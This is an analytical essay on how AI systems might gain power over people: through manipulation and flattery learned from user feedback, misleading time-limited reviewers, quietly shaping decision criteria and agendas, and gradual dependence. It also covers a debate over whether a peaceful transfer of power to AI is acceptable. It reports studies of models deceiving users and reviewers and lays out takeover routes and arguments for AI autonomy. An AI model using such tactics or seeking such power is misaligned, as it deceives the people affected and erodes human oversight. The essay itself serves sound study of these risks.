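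In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. Some attempts to train away the manipulation made it subtler.

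The users were simulated, and the model was much weaker than current ones. But in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training signals that kept flattery in check. Its standard tests had missed the problem, although a few testers had felt that something was slightly off.

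Later work suggests that the incentive remains. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers and voters. Sales rose by 6 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, although the models were told to stay truthful. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers more highly and trusted the model more, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A company that follows its users' ratings could therefore make a model more manipulative while its customers become happier.

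AI systems can also learn to mislead the people who review their work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then asked people with limited time to check the models' answers. The models got better at convincing the checkers but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. This required no plan to deceive, because the training rewarded whatever answers people approved.

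### Whether a slight advantage would be enough

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that an AI would need to be only slightly better at persuasion than the best humans. It could study everything a person had written, wait for a good moment, and try many people at once. Those it won over would add their power to its own. The few people who run AI companies may be unusually willing to believe that their own systems mean well. Some politicians and cult leaders have also gained enormous influence largely by talking.

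The usual objection is that people adapt to attempts to persuade them. Humans have been persuading and resisting each other for as long as they have had language, so there may be less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. Powerful people are also used to flattery and lobbying, and their rivals watch them. For every charismatic leader who succeeded, many others with similar talents and ambitions failed, and those who succeeded usually needed a crisis.

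Adaptation can greatly reduce the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI that needs access from any one of ten engineers approaches them one by one. Each engineer who refuses has a 30 per cent chance of reporting the attempt, and a report ends the campaign. The AI's chance of success then falls from 65 per cent to about 27 per cent.

Even if an AI persuades the people who make a decision, the decision may not last. In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. No AI was involved, but an AI that had persuaded those four people to dismiss him would have met the same resistance.

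This reply works best against influence that people notice. Engineers might report a threat or a strange request for access, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial noticed nothing they could have reported. However, they had no stake in how anyone weighted the farms, and no colleague argued for the other option. There is no comparable evidence that an AI can get an experienced executive to make a large, contested decision against her interests.

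An AI might not have to win that argument if it can influence enough of the smaller decisions beforehand. The system seeking the copper mine may gain more by drafting the criteria the board will use to judge applications than by arguing for the mine at the final meeting. Drafting them would take only ordinary skill at persuasion, and the board members might later defend the criteria as their own.

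## Whether people could take the power back

If the licensing board learns that an AI system wrote the criteria it used to approve the mine, it can write new ones, and the government can revoke the licence. People sometimes undo far larger commitments. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. By 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the share was about 15 per cent, although Europeans paid very high energy prices in the meantime.

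Europe managed this because Norway, the United States and others also had gas to sell. Anyone who predicts that AI will hold power permanently has to explain why people couldn't escape by finding a substitute or passing a law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores people's effective influence from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only their influence at the time of assessment. The paper adds that people might keep their formal authority after losing their influence and any means of restoring it. For example, the board could keep voting after nobody was left who could judge an application without the system.

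### What people can withhold

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up within five days.

Labour protects people in this way only while it is hard to replace. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that strikes and civil disobedience might fail if AI workers could take the strikers' places. The warning is about human rulers, but an AI system in control of a government would benefit just as much from being able to replace strikers. If Lee is right that AI will need people for physical work for another fifty years, electricians will be able to strike effectively long after accountants no longer can.

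People can also refuse to buy things. But most households get most of their money from wages, so a worker whom AI replaces may lose her power as a customer along with her power to strike. If she lives on a state benefit, she can still boycott a shop, but only while the government keeps paying her. And a consumer boycott would do little harm to a company that sells mainly to other automated companies.

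People can still vote even if no one needs their work or money. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out, but they may have no such check on the AI systems that officials rely on. They may not know what those systems did, or why. A new president might also have to keep the same systems because government departments can't work without them.

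Finally, people can switch a system off. They need legal authority, access to the computers it runs on, and some way of doing its work afterwards. A government can usually obtain the authority and the access if the computers are in its territory. Doing the work depends on skills that people may lose if they stop using them.

### Losing power when nobody takes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose most of these means of resistance even if no AI system sought power. Its premise is that societies serve people as well as they do partly because people have some direct control over institutions, through voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if its leaders care little about them.

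AI could remove this need in the economy first. As it became cheaper than people at more and more jobs, companies that kept their human workers would lose business to companies that replaced them. People would earn a smaller share of what the economy produced, so companies would have less reason to produce what people wanted. People would also lose management jobs, and with them much of their say in how companies behaved.

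The state would change for similar reasons. If it raised its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing, it could ignore people whose work and cooperation it once needed. Culture could also change if AI systems wrote most of the news, songs and conversation that people encountered. Ideas might then spread because they held people's attention or suited the AI systems passing them on, whether or not they helped anyone live well.

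If people lost influence in one of these areas, they would be more likely to lose it in the others. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favoured automation, and AI-written media could make those laws seem normal. A government might then replace more of its staff with AI to keep up with rival countries. People can ordinarily use their influence in one area to correct problems in another, as when voters force a company to stop polluting a river. They couldn't easily do this if they were losing influence in every area at once.

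The process could start before AI systems work independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. For example, a law firm whose lawyers sign whatever their AI assistants draft might take clients from more careful firms because it is faster and cheaper. The values expressed in legal work may then change, even though a lawyer still signs every document.

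*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, compares the danger to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services and many government jobs. But neither country gives its citizens much political power, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would become poor.

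Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less so. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. This history fits the conclusion in *Position* that governments should pass the tax while they still have reasons to care what citizens want.

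Kulveit's account could hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so it doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. Evidence that models are obedient therefore does little to refute it. Obedience might even speed up the process if owners mostly ask their systems to cut costs.

A power-seeking system could exploit the same weakness through ordinary advice. It might advise a port to dismiss the last crew who could run the cranes by hand, or a ministry to close the college that trained them. Its figures could be accurate, and an honest system might give the same advice. Once nobody else could run the port, the system would have gained leverage over the city without anyone noticing. A law ordering its removal would also be much harder to enforce.

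### How dependence reinforces itself

Each step towards dependence on AI can make the next one harder to refuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, describes businesses that first give AI systems their emails and eventually whole departments and supply chains. When AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up. Human oversight slows the company down, so managers who insist on it lose to competitors who don't. Armed forces face the same pressure, because removing AI from the military might leave a country open to attack.

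In the later stage, called "irreversible entanglement", an economy can't remove its AI systems without risking collapse, much as a modern country can't turn off its power grid. People have also lost the skills to take over the systems' work.

A hypothetical port handles 100 ships a week with AI and could handle 80 by hand. If the city switches the AI off, it loses 20 per cent of its traffic. Over the next ten years traffic doubles to 200 ships a week, while the staff, who never practise, lose a tenth of their remaining manual capacity each year. They could then handle only about 28 ships, so the city would lose 86 per cent of its traffic if it switched the AI off. Regular drills could have kept the manual capacity at 80, but the city would still lose 60 per cent, because it would have come to rely on more ships than its staff could ever have handled by hand.

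On these figures, "irreversible" seems too strong a word for much of what Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A city that could cope with losing 60 per cent of its shipping for a year could retrain people in that time. But it would probably be unwilling to do so before a crisis, because the AI brings benefits every week and the danger may never materialise.

Reliance can grow in the same way for a single person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical version of Kulveit's argument for someone who consults an AI that can only give advice. It treats the person's reliance as changing over time, so the AI's influence can change too. An adviser that is harmless in its first month may become harmful by its fifth year, even if it can still only give advice.

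### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this loss of control using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if the whole group adopts any option that every member of the coalition prefers. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

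The five-member licensing board decides by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are 10 ways to choose three members from five. Automation or new AI members would change the count:

| Board | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 people and 2 AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 |
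| 5 people and 4 AIs | 5 | 126 | 1 |

One of the three mechanisms Moon and Boudreaux distinguish is AI replacing people as decision-makers, as when a board shrinks from five people to three. They call this human disenfranchisement, which is narrower than humanity's loss of influence over civilisation.

AI systems could also join the group that decides. On a board of five people and four AIs, people have a majority, but they can overrule the AIs only if all five agree, while the AIs need just one person to side with them. Copies of the same model would probably vote together much more often than five people would, so counting the possible coalitions may understate the AIs' power.

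The third mechanism is agenda control, in which an AI shapes the options that people see. If an AI reads forty applications and passes three to a five-member board, the members keep their full voting power, but they can't approve an application that the AI discarded, even if all five would have preferred it. In effect, the AI has a veto over every application. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know what the AI has left out.

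In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system or a human dictator, so a count of coalitions must also record their members. Reaching the end state also doesn't prove that people could never leave it. Absolute monarchs could in theory decide everything, but many lost their thrones because soldiers and officials stopped obeying them.

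Boudreaux gives three reasons why power might be harder to take back from AI. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be complex and expensive. The first reason would be decisive if the systems had also replaced the soldiers and officials. The other two are matters of degree, and organisations can test them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the staff and knowledge they would need to do it.

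They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as infrastructure and the armed forces. Organizations could easily comply with such a rule while still leaving the decisions to AI. In Anthropic's trial, every analyst had full authority over the analysis, but most adopted the agent's choices.

### What happens to skills

Some studies directly support the claim that people lose skills when they rely on AI, though most covered a few months or less. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months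 after.

The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the doctors were busier in the second, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully once they were used to having help, which would be easier to reverse.

People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without access, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software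 library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and did not finish the programming tasks significantly faster.

Aviation has a long history of automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people might still be able to operate a port's cranes after years of automation but struggle to decide where each ship should go.

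### What happens when the system stops

A sudden loss of AI shows more directly how much people rely on it. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority effectively banned ChatGPT for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban began, then recovered.

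The recovery is less reassuring because the use of tools for getting round internet restrictions also rose in Italy, so some programmers may have recovered by getting ChatGPT back. But Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT for only a few months, and most presumably remembered how to work without it. Programmers who now leave most of their coding to agents might have a harder time.

Computer systems can fail much faster than people can restore them, even when everyone wants them back and knows how to fix them. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A government that switched off an AI system on purpose would also have to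 replace the work the system did.

In each of these cases, people still had the older method or could restore the system within weeks, so none of them is evidence that a society has passed a point of no return. They do suggest that a plan to "just switch it off" is worth little unless somebody has tried it.

### Shares and ballots

People may not need jobs to keep their power if they own the AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than six million people. A country with a large enough fund could pay its citizens well even if none of them worked, and the citizens could use their shareholder votes to control the companies.

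This is a good reply to the claim that automation must make people poor, but a weaker one to the claim that they will lose influence. In the United States the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares, so ownership as it stands would protect few people. Even shareholders may receive dividends without controlling much if they can't understand a company's decisions, or could replace its AI managers only with similar ones. They also keep their shares only as long as the state enforces their claim.

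Voters could make ownership more equal, or tax the companies and share out the money. The treatment of pensioners suggests that political rights can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Pensioners supply little labour, but governments in many democracies treat them rather generously, largely because they vote. This counts against the usual objection that a state with no need for its citizens would stop listening to them.

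The parallel with pensioners is imperfect because they live among working people who love them and expect to become pensioners themselves. No country has tried to maintain a democracy in which almost nobody's work matters. The examples of pensioners and Norway both suggest that rights last better when people secure them before losing their economic importance, so a law's timing matters as much as its content.

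### Help from AI systems

AI could also help people keep control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that agents could guide citizens through complicated decisions, detect attempts to manipulate them, and help them organise against companies or governments. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a future in which voters could decide hundreds of ballot questions with AI's help. A system that people trusted might also warn them that they were becoming too dependent.

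A warning helps only if people can act on it. A shipping company might get a correct warning from its AI that its staff were forgetting how to work without AI. But if retraining them raised costs by 5 per cent, the company might lose its customers to a competitor that ignored the same warning. Governments could require every company to retrain its staff, but competitors in other countries might still charge less.

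An AI can also reduce people's options while helping them as they intended. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulated a person choosing among actions while an AI gently nudged them towards the one it judged most valuable. Because the AI also influenced how valuable the actions became, the person could end up with far fewer worthwhile options. When the AI instead penalised choices that would reduce the person's future agency, the person kept those options. The simulation was simple and its nudges were assumed, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. But it suggests that developers could address the problem by giving AI systems the aim of keeping people's options open as well as doing what they ask.

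Rival AI systems might also protect people. If one system makes an unreasonable demand, its customers can switch to another, and if a system tries to gain power, other systems may block it. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single AI could hold a society to ransom, provided that the rivals run on different models and don't coordinate.

Competition protects people much less against gradual disempowerment, because competition drives it. Ten rival AI companies might each replace their staff with AI for fear of falling behind the other nine. People could then switch between the ten suppliers, but they couldn't give up all ten at once. Similarly, a country that can heat its homes only with gas still depends on gas, even if it can buy from ten sellers.

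### Whether people would sit still for it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks a smooth decline is unrealistic. He objects that scenarios such as Kulveit's include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that have accompanied other major technologies. As a result, he argues, they show societies sliding into catastrophe with hardly anyone trying to stop it.

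Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their jobs and their political influence might strike or vote against it while they still could. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks it could come before any comparable leap in AI.

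Probably the best reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would run its full course is that people could hold a general strike because they fear losing power, before they have lost it. But fear can also increase reliance on AI. A government that expects a rival country to gain an advantage from AI may automate faster, and workers who expect to lose their jobs may use AI more to keep up. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and trends to reverse. If he is right, some places may keep enough people who know how to run a port without AI to teach people elsewhere.

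## Whether power that people agreed to is still disempowerment

People may be able to take power back from an AI system but not want to. The miners like their wages, the town likes its new clinic, and the government would sign its contract again. Anyone who claims that these people are disempowered has to explain what is wrong with an arrangement they chose.

### Three tests for a generous employer

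In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit treats freedom as not having a master, so he thinks even unused power can dominate. In his view, a power holder dominates people if it could interfere with them arbitrarily, without being forced to respect their interests as they see them. A tax inspector interferes with people constantly but doesn't dominate them, because he has to follow the law and they can appeal.

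Of the two views that Bales finds in Allen's work, one depends instead on intended benefit and the other on actual benefit. A hypothetical AI system that runs a copper mine shows how the three tests differ. It pays 30 per cent more than anyone else would, because well-paid miners dig more copper. In one version, the miners could find similar work nearby and take complaints to a tribunal that can overrule the system. In the other, there is no other work within 200 miles, and the system can dismiss anyone without giving a reason.

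| Test | Other jobs and a tribunal | No other jobs and no appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system ignore the miners' interests unchecked? (Pettit) | No, so it doesn't dominate them | Yes, so it dominates them |
| Does it use its power for their benefit? (Allen) | No, so it dominates them | No, so it dominates them |
| Do they in fact benefit? (Allen) | Yes, so it doesn't dominate them | Yes, so it doesn't dominate them |

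Only Pettit's test distinguishes between the two mines. It is also more useful in practice, because it shows that a second employer or a tribunal might make the isolated mine legitimate, while another pay rise would not. A second supplier would protect a hospital in the same way.

Some critics object that almost no one is free by Pettit's standard, since a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on one person. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so he can reply that courts and police greatly reduce it without removing it. That reply is probably enough for judging an employer, but it means that anyone who claims an AI dominates people also needs to say how much.

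### A kind master

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that once computers got control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and might, with luck, become their pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that an AI's kindness would not make this acceptable. A superintelligent AI that interfered only for people's own good would be a benevolent dictator, even if it asked people what they wanted before it acted, because it could stop asking.

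Sparrow also considers an AI that would never want to harm people. He admits that this case stretches ordinary ideas about freedom to their limits, but still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks citizens are free under a government partly because they could ultimately overthrow it. Pettit suggests that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people would instead try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners, in case it changed its mind.

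Sparrow's argument assumes, following Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. That assumption doesn't hold for the agent that ran the shop in San Francisco, which Andon Labs could switch off. So whether Sparrow's conclusion applies to a particular system depends on whether people could take the power back. Bales adds that a group of AI systems might set up institutions that stopped any of them from controlling people. These could work rather like a constitution, though people would have to rely on the AI systems to uphold them.

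In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) grants that a friendly AI would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. Luck points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally well to God, who could also interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, which many people would be reluctant to do.

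Luck then compares two futures. In both, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI can't act against human wishes, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although its people are less free. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because children could not get proper care or intimacy otherwise.

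The alien example makes the decision look easier than it would be. Readers know that the AI was right to step in, but the people in the story would know only that it had stepped in and that they couldn't overrule it. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because children grow up and courts can remove them from cruel parents. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master. If his argument works, it shows that disempowerment could be worth accepting, not that it hasn't happened.

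### Agreement that the powerful party produced

The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective power may prevent conflict by shaping what people want. One of his examples comes from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago acted to control its pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Gary had grown up around one company, U.S. Steel, and for years hardly anyone there raised the subject, although the company did little to stop people from doing so.

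A pollster who visited Gary in 1955 might have found few complaints and concluded that residents accepted the smoke. But if they kept quiet because of the company's power, their silence can't justify that power. The philosopher Bernard Williams stated a similar principle about coercion, that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the very power being justified. If an AI system first persuades a town to love the mine and then wins a vote on it, the vote does very little to justify the system's power under this principle.

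Lukes's argument is hard to apply without insulting people. A miner who enjoys her job, for example, may not like being told that she was taught to enjoy it. Parents, schools and advertisements shape everyone's wishes, so Lukes needs a way to distinguish ordinary influence from the kind that invalidates consent.

The philosopher Moti Gorin argued in 2014 that a manipulator can leave someone's reason intact and even give her good reasons, if he doesn't choose them because they are good. Michael Klenk similarly describes manipulators as careless about whether their methods help the other person see her reasons. For example, an AI system might truthfully tell a town council that a mine would create 400 jobs. If it chose that fact only because it predicted the fact would persuade the council, and would have used a horoscope if that worked better, it may be manipulating the council on these accounts.

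This notion is broader than deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, and it would include what many barristers do. But it identifies a problem that a check for false statements would miss. An AI trained to say whatever changes people's minds may state accurate facts only because they persuade people, and may stop being accurate when accurate facts no longer do.

Another test is whether people would stand by their agreement if they learned how the other side had obtained it. The flour mill that accepted new terms because of a forged letter would want its old terms back. A council that learned why the AI had mentioned the 400 jobs might not mind, because the jobs are real. This test doesn't require an outsider to decide what people should want, but it fails if the AI has also changed how they would react to finding out.

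In an online discussion of Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), one commenter imagined AI systems inventing an ideology so infectious that people would willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. Matthew Barnett, who thinks a peaceful transfer of power to AI could be good, replied that it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative scenarios, and that most realistic cases would be somewhere in between. He is probably right, but if nobody can tell whether people consented freely, a defender of the transfer can't rely on their consent either.

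### Bargains that leave both sides better off

Even an informed and willing agreement can be unfair. Suppose a miner could earn $20,000 a year elsewhere, and her work is worth $100,000 a year to the mine. The AI system that runs the mine offers her $25,000. She understands the offer and accepts it. She gains $5,000 a year, and the mine gains $75,000.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can exploit someone even if she consents to it and benefits. He considered a price fair if it was roughly what a competitive market would have produced. If rival mines would have bid her wage up to $70,000, the offer of $25,000 takes unfair advantage of their absence.

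This leads to a well-known puzzle, because the system would have done the miner no wrong by never opening the mine, which would have left her with $20,000. It seems odd that offering her $25,000 could be worse. One answer is that a party may be free to refuse a deal but not to set whatever terms it likes if it makes one. That seems reasonable, but governments still have reason to be careful, since banning the deal without replacing it would cost her $5,000 a year.

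Advanced AI would cause a further problem for Wertheimer's test. If a robot could do the miner's job for $3,000 a year, a competitive market would pay her about $3,000, so an offer of $4,000 would look generous by that test. The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis avoids this problem by defining exploitation as using power over someone's vulnerability to enrich yourself. He imagines a man who finds another in a pit and offers to pull him out only if he signs a sweatshop contract. By Vrousalis's definition, the contract is exploitative whatever the market rate for rescues.

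But a mine owner with cheap robots would have no reason to hire the miner, and an employer can't exploit someone it doesn't employ. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists was nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. If AI systems came to do most work, whether people owned anything would matter more than whether their wages were fair.

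### The case for a peaceful transfer

Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. His essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) describes peaceful disempowerment as an outcome in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but continue to live alongside AI systems without violence. His definition excludes outcomes in which AI systems steal people's wealth or heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive.

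Much of his case depends on the difference between people's share of income and the amount they receive. In a 2024 comment on Dung's paper, he complained that "disempowerment" could describe a world where humans receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very well. He thinks that outcome is acceptable and more or less what to expect. If people's share of income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent while the economy grew 300-fold, their total income would triple.

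His historical parallel is the landed aristocracy. Industrialisation greatly reduced its influence, but many landowners invested in the new industries and grew richer, and many of those who didn't still lived comfortably. Most of the new wealth did not come at the landowners' expense. Few people now regret that the aristocracy lost its dominance, partly because everyone else gained so much.

Barnett also thinks that AI systems may have a moral claim to freedom. Parents don't expect a grown-up daughter to exist for their benefit, and he sees no reason to treat a sufficiently sophisticated AI differently just because it is made of silicon. In the discussion of Carlsmith's framework, he imagined robots functionally identical to humans, including in their ability to feel happiness and pain. He argued that if these robots lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth, this would be no more objectionable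 than a group of humans doing so. People who fear a peaceful takeover should therefore be able to say how the AI systems they fear differ from these robots.

One possible answer is that the robots are assumed to have feelings, whereas nobody knows whether real AI systems will. Barnett thinks that advanced systems probably will have experiences that matter. He also leans towards the view that having preferences is what counts morally, and an AI might have preferences without feeling anything. Someone who rejects that view can accept everything he says about the robots and still see no moral value in a trading program getting rich.

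*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI that shares people's goals could be a great improvement, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. By Pettit's test, it matters a lot whether people could reverse the handover. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate still chooses her surgeon, but she would have much less control if she could never leave the hospital.

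### What happened to the aristocracy

Barnett took the aristocratic parallel from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who meant it as a warning. Millidge points out that the aristocracy owned most of the capital when industry needed enormous investment, and also controlled the political system, but still lost its position. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the same point in an interview with Robert Wiblin and added that kings who once held absolute power ended up as figureheads. Barnett and his critics therefore largely agree that ownership would not keep humans in charge, but they disagree about whether humans would be all right afterwards.

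Aristocrats lost their dominance to other humans, who needed the same food and air and wanted courts to protect their houses. AI systems might not share these needs. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, raised a different problem with the parallel. Other classes gained on the aristocracy by earning wages, but anyone could make more copies of an AI worker, which would push its wages down to the cost of running it. Humans would also start with all the wealth. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would get rich by working, though they might still control wealth that humans own.

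In a discussion of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Ian Turner asked Barnett what humans would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that humans would have property and could live on it, as retired people do. Turner replied that AI systems would probably manage capital better than humans, and so would eventually own all of it.

Suppose humans begin with 99 per cent of all capital and earn 5 per cent a year, while AI systems begin with 1 per cent and earn 10 per cent. If everyone reinvests everything, the AI systems will catch up in about 99 years. By then, humans will be more than 120 times richer than they were at the start. Turner's argument shows that humans would lose their share of capital, which Barnett accepts, but not that they would become poor. They could become poor if they had to spend more than their capital earned, like a retired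 person who sells a few shares every year and lives longer than expected.

All of this assumes that the law would keep protecting human property. Barnett thought it could, because most people don't live in fear of the rest of society even though any one of them is helpless against it. Turner asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have established a law that kept humans out of their habitat. People are safe from the rest of society largely because it consists of people who want the same protection for themselves, but AI systems would need a reason of their own to protect humans.

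In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, suggests that AIs with property rights would have a reason not to seize people's property, because every owner would fear losing their own once seizures became normal. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, discusses a precedent that poses a problem for this argument. British settlers in Tasmania respected one another's property while they drove the Aboriginal Tasmanians off their land. Owners can apparently deny a group property rights without worrying much about their own, if they are confident that they won't be excluded too.

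### Who would buy the farmland

The hardest case for Barnett came up in a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where a commenter asked him about AI systems that lawfully buy farmland and use it for something else, until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Another commenter imagined AI systems ending up with the rights to all the water.

Barnett replied that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, whether humans or AI systems caused it. He thought this unlikely, because automation would create such abundance that supporting everyone would be easy. People could live on dividends, savings, government benefits, charity or help from relatives, and some could do jobs for which customers prefer humans, such as childcare. The first commenter doubted there would be nearly enough of these jobs, and did not want more than 90 per cent of humanity to depend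 on welfare or charity after losing the bargaining power that work gives them.

Abundance in general doesn't guarantee that people can afford any particular thing. A family might earn $60,000 and spend $12,000 on food. If its income tripled to $180,000 but demand for land from AI systems made food 20 times more expensive, the same food would cost $240,000. Better technology might keep food prices from rising with land prices, for example by growing food in tall buildings with cheap energy. But Barnett's argument holds only if the supply of essentials grows faster than AI systems' demand for the same resources, and overall economic growth doesn't ensure that.

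Every sale in this story could be voluntary, and the farmers are glad to sell. But people who had no part in the sales would later go hungry because of them, so even perfect consent between buyers and sellers would not show that the outcome was legitimate. It would be a case of incapacitation, perhaps without domination, since the AI systems would not be telling anyone what to do.

Such power would also involve some force. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenant families, often to make room for sheep. The evictions were generally legal, and officers of the law sometimes removed families who refused to leave. If hungry people walked onto an AI system's land to plant potatoes, somebody would have to remove them too. If the state used force to defend the AI's title to the land, the AI would not need weapons of its own.

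Barnett's concession that a lawful and peaceful process could end badly matters more than his forecast, because it means he needs a further condition, such as a guaranteed minimum standard of living, and someone able to enforce it. A law that protects humans gives them little security if they no longer have any say in changing it. One commenter in the discussion of Carlsmith's framework feared that AI systems might use legitimate means to reduce people's rights, and then their numbers, until a small population remained in something like a nature reserve.

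### Fairness to AI systems and the decision to build them

Much of this dispute combines a question about justice with a question about prudence. It may be unjust to take money from an AI system that earned it fairly and cares what happens to it. Whether people should build millions of such systems is a separate question of prudence, and they have to answer it before the systems exist and have rights that could be violated.

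A reply to Barnett's example of the identical robots makes this distinction. The commenter agreed that people should let such robots accumulate wealth, but was more concerned with the responsibilities of the robots' creators. The commenter argued that if an oracle said a nursery full of babies would one day have enormous influence over the world, it would be right to raise them with unusual care, and that this would not deny them any rights. Barnett had also written, in the comment containing his example, that people should try to shape the future well.

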